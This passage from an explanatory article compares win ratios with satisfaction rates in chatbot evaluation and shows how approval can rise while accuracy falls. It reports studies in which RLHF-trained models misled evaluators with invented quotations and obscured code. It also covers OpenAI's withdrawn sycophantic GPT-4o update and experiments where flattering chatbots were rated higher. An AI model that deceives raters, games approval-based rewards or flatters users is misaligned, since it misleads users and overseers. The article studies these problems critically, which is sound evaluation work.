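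The result in the last row can also occur with a single, consistent rater. Suppose the old version fails on 8 of 100 prompts, and the new version fixes six of those failures without adding any. A rater who prefers satisfactory answers to unsatisfactory ones gives the new version six wins. If each version still wins 46 comparisons overall, the new version must have won 40 and lost 46 of the others. Its answers have become slightly less appealing where the old ones were already good enough. A bank might gladly accept that in a customer service assistant, because a wrong answer about a payment does it more harm than a dull one.

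The third row is the reversal from the 100-prompt example, in which the model that won more often also failed more often. Both numbers are correct in such a case. The developer has to decide whether the extra wins justify the extra failures, which depends on how much harm a failed answer does. Failures matter more when users ask about drug doses, where a wrong answer could put someone in hospital, than when they ask for birthday poems.

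### Why flat satisfaction doesn't prove that style won

In the second row, raters prefer the new answers but don't find more of them satisfactory. The developer may have only made the answers friendlier or tidier, which is a reasonable first guess when the two versions share most of their knowledge. The same pattern also appears when the satisfaction rate is already so high that it has little room to rise.

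Suppose raters approve 96% of the old version's answers and 96% of the new one's, and the new version has a win ratio of 65%. The new version could get this result by opening every answer with a warm sentence, or by adding accurate details to answers that were already good enough, such as which Lisbon attractions are closed on Saturdays. The two numbers would be the same in both cases, although only the added details give the user new information.

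A finer grading scale can show some differences that a yes-or-no verdict misses. In the experiment by An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave acceptable answers to 99% of requests after ordinary training on one dataset and to about 97% after training on answers alone. The shares of excellent answers were 97% and 91%, a gap of six points rather than about two.

Stricter standards have a similar effect. In the threshold model from earlier, the satisfaction rates of models that average 1.5 and 1.8 differ by 3.1 points when the threshold is 0. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the rates to 50.0% and 61.8%, which widens the gap to 11.8 points.

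But neither remedy separates style from substance, because raters may give "excellent" only to answers with a pleasant tone. To separate them, the developer needs to check something that style can't supply, such as whether each factual statement is true or whether the answer meets every requirement in the request. Microsoft ran separate checks of this kind on MAI-Thinking-1. If accuracy and completeness improve along with the wins, the new version has better substance even if its satisfaction rate is flat. If they stay level in a test large enough to detect a useful change, style is the more likely explanation for the wins.

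The developer can also test style directly by having an editor put both answers into the same plain format and tone without changing their content. New raters then compare the edited versions. If a win ratio of 65% falls to about 50%, most of the lead came from presentation, but if it stays near 65%, most of the lead came from content. The editor must be careful, because cutting a long answer can remove useful facts. Style control costs less than this test, but its results are less certain.

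A satisfaction rate may also look flat because the change is too small for the test to detect, as in the Tamil study. The developer should therefore publish a margin of error for the change in satisfaction. A measured change of zero is much stronger evidence that satisfaction stayed the same if the margin is one point than if it is 15 points.

### How to collect both numbers

A developer can avoid many of these problems by collecting both kinds of verdict on the same answers, from the same group of raters.

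1. **Rate single answers first.** Each rater sees one answer to a prompt and decides whether it is satisfactory, using written criteria. Nobody sees both answers to the same prompt at this stage. A separate accuracy check, by people who can look things up, helps later if wins and satisfaction disagree.
2. **Compare the answers second.** When the single ratings are finished, raters see the same answers in pairs, without model names and in random order. Ideally, each pair goes to someone who hasn't rated either answer.
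3. **Separate the two kinds of tie.** The form offers "both good" and "both bad", and the developer publishes the counts of both along with the wins and losses.
4. **Split the results by type of prompt.** The developer chooses the types before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the split that makes the new version look best.

The single ratings come first because a rater who has already seen a better answer may judge the other one more harshly. For 1,000 prompts, this procedure needs at least 2,000 single ratings and 1,000 comparisons. Using several raters per answer would be better but would cost more.

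The split by type can reveal changes that cancel out in the totals. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives these results:

| Prompts | Old version satisfactory | New version satisfactory | New version's wins, losses and ties | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 writing requests | 90% | 95% | 310, 115, 75 | 72.9% |
| 500 factual questions | 85% | 80% | 220, 200, 80 | 52.4% |
| All 1,000 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 530, 315, 155 | 62.7% |

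The new version satisfies people more often than the old one on writing requests and less often on factual questions. These changes cancel out in the totals, where wins are up and satisfaction is flat, so the totals alone could suggest that the new version is merely more charming. The developer could keep the new version for writing and look for the cause of the factual failures before releasing it more widely. If three-quarters of real requests were for writing, the new version would satisfy users 91.25% of the time, compared with 88.75% for the old one.

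Both sets of verdicts cover the same answers, so the developer can also sort the comparisons by which answers passed. Where both passed, the win ratio shows which version's acceptable answers people prefer. Where only one passed, that answer should usually win. Suppose only the old version passed on 40 of the factual questions, but raters who saw the two answers together chose the new version's answer on 15 of them. Either the single ratings were too harsh, or raters comparing the answers chose ones that should have failed. Someone who knows the subject should read those 15 pairs before the developer advertises the win ratio.

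## Can both numbers rise while the answers get worse?

Both numbers can rise while the answers get worse, because both measure people's opinions of the answers. A second measure corrects only for faults that it doesn't share with the first, so errors that raters miss or flattery that they enjoy can raise both.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers from the old version of a model and 1,000 from the new one, and approve every answer in which they notice no error. The old version gets 100 answers wrong, and raters notice half of those errors. The new version gets 150 wrong, but its explanations are so smooth that raters notice only 30. Satisfaction rises from 95% to 97% while accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The new version will probably win most comparisons too, since raters who see no error in either answer may well choose the smoother one. This result belongs in the row of the four-pattern table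 where wins and satisfaction both go up.

Raters probably miss many errors. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, early Arena voters hardly penalised minor ones.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with accuracy before and after RLHF (training on human feedback). It used two small models, one for reading-comprehension questions and one for programming.

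The reading model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

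The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward based on people's verdicts on single arguments and once with a reward based on Chatbot Arena's pairwise votes. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which is similar to how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
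|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on single arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, pairwise votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, raters who had the passage did worse than chance after the training.

The reading model had become better at inventing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which some faulty programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the students could easily find its mistake. The students weren't careless, since they spent an average of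 558 seconds on the later programs and 540 on the earlier ones.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for being correct. Accuracy improved, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters can therefore miss a real improvement as well as reward a false one.

### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the team trained the reading model. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, so in 86% to 88% of cases the model didn't have enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

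In a rerun with the full stories, a newer base model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The rerun covered only the version with Arena votes, and the human ratings were not repeated. The code had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, but the programming model was not retrained.

Wen's team replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies cut long texts in training, and said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human raters who don't have time to check a long document.

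The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the faults were in the training, and the evaluators had the full passage when they approved more of the wrong answers. The study is still good evidence that approval can rise without accuracy, though developers who train their models properly may see this less often. It has no human side-by-side test, so it doesn't show directly that a win ratio would have risen too.

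### Which faults do people notice?

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with paid online workers, one on factual errors and one on one-sided answers. In both, each worker read ten questions with one answer to each and rated their satisfaction on a four-point scale.

For the experiment on errors, the researchers chose questions that are hard for search systems because some of the top results don't contain the answer. A chatbot that answers anyway may make something up. One question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina, and the wrong one was Penedès in Catalonia, which doesn't produce Malbec. Some workers saw the wrong answer with a link to a real page about wine tours in Penedès. Others saw either the correct or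 the wrong answer without a source.

Neither the errors nor the missing sources significantly affected the average satisfaction of the 96 workers. Those who said they knew a topic well were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Workers may have noticed something, because the published table gives a 1.4% probability that chance alone would produce such a difference in how correct they thought the answers were. That effect was tiny, but it is significant by the study's own 5% standard, although the text reports no significant effects. The effect of errors on satisfaction also varied between questions, so an error may have mattered for some questions.

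In the experiment on one-sided answers, 27 workers rated answers on debated topics, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. One version of each answer covered several views equally, another mentioned several but developed only one, and a third gave a single view. Workers noticed the difference and were less satisfied with narrow answers, though the effects were small to medium. Of 64 comments that described an answer as lacking diversity, 43 came with a low satisfaction rating.

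The results probably differ because a reader who knows people disagree about Nixon can tell that an answer gives only one side. The sentence about Penedès reads as smoothly as the one about Mendoza, so finding the error takes knowledge of wine or some research. The number of workers doesn't explain the difference, since the experiment on errors had more than three times as many.

These workers earned $3 for ten answers and had little reason to check anything, whereas someone booking a holiday might look up the wineries first. But the researchers chose errors they considered easy to detect, and real errors may be harder to spot.

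A satisfaction rate may therefore fall when answers are one-sided but not when they contain invented facts. In a pairwise comparison, raters may notice a contradiction if one model recommends Mendoza and the other Penedès, but there is no contradiction to notice if both recommend Penedès.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

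The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, in which the model answers prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI says such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they include both ratings of single answers and comparisons between answers.

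Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy either. It chose the favourable user data over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The thumbs ratings were used in both training and testing. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts thumbs-ups then records an improvement. Side-by-side comparisons could have exposed the problem only if users preferred the less flattering answer.

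After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to test some releases earlier with volunteers.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and described its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how strongly either kind of feedback favoured the update, or whether the thumbs ratings did more harm than the other changes. But the case shows that a company can collect both kinds of user feedback and still release a model it has to withdraw within days.

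### Do people rate flattering models higher?

Later experiments provide the figures that OpenAI didn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Reddit users had already judged the person in each imagined dispute to be in the wrong.

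Across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot for similar questions. But they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the tone of the replies. Sycophantic replies had much the same effect on people's judgement of the dispute whether they were warm or machine-like. A leaderboard that adjusted for a friendly tone would probably leave much of sycophancy's advantage, because that advantage comes from what the reply says about the user's behaviour.

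People also favour sycophancy when they can compare chatbots. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

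More flattery doesn't always mean higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the resulting chatbots. The chatbot told to put accuracy above agreement averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. Two versions told to be more agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary model. The ordinary model already agreed with users often, so there may have been little left to gain from more agreement.

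Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the accurate chatbot for disagreeing or for how it disagreed. A version that disagreed more tactfully might have scored as well as the others. The topics also had no right answers, so participants could not penalise a chatbot for abandoning a correct one.

### Checking answers against known facts

A developer can look for errors that raters miss by asking questions with known answers. Naveed and Fain did this with the TruthfulQA test and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. At the end, the chatbot instructed to be accurate gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. In the human discussions, people were significantly less satisfied with the accurate chatbot than with either of the other two.

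All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test in which nobody argues with the model. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the versions were equally reliable. OpenAI's offline tests were similarly limited, because none was designed to detect sycophancy.

Checking answers also takes a large sample. A developer would need to check about 900 answers from each version to have a 90% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% in the opening example, if each version answered different questions. The method works only for requests that have an answer key.

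### Expert raters with time and sources

For long or technical answers, a developer can pay people who know the subject to read the sources and take as long as they need. Three to five people per question, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions. Evaluators who had three minutes disagreed with that key in more than 40% of cases even before the RLHF training. The model's misleading arguments caused some of those errors, but the short time limit probably contributed too.

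People with expertise or access to sources may miss problems if they lack time. The experienced programmers in the same study still misjudged 45.7% of the programs after training. Łajewska and colleagues' workers could open the links in the answers, but bad sources didn't significantly lower their satisfaction.

The main drawback is cost, which Wen and colleagues consider too high for large-scale use. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words and takes about 15 minutes to read. If 250 questions each had a separate passage and four readers, the reading alone would take 250 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for one rater with three minutes per question. Experts can also have a correct impression that they can't explain or measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did, and a company may then trust its user data instead.

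### Measuring what happens afterwards

Another check is whether people do better after using the model. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little machine learning experience debugged programs with the help of two chatbots, one that accepted their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. A satisfaction survey would have missed the harm, though 24 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

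Cheng and colleagues looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in their dispute. After sycophantic replies, 50% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 75% after replies that didn't take the writer's side. This analysis was exploratory, and an apology isn't always the right response to a conflict. Participants also wrote the letters during the experiment, straight after reading the reply, so the letters don't show whether they made up with anyone.

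Measuring outcomes can also show no clear difference between models. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write emails with feedback from the four chatbots. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between the groups. The chatbots may have been equally useful for this task, or the emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

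Results over weeks or months are even harder to collect. To learn whether its chatbot's advice had helped someone repair a friendship, a company would have to contact that person later. Many people wouldn't reply, and other events would have affected the friendship in the meantime.
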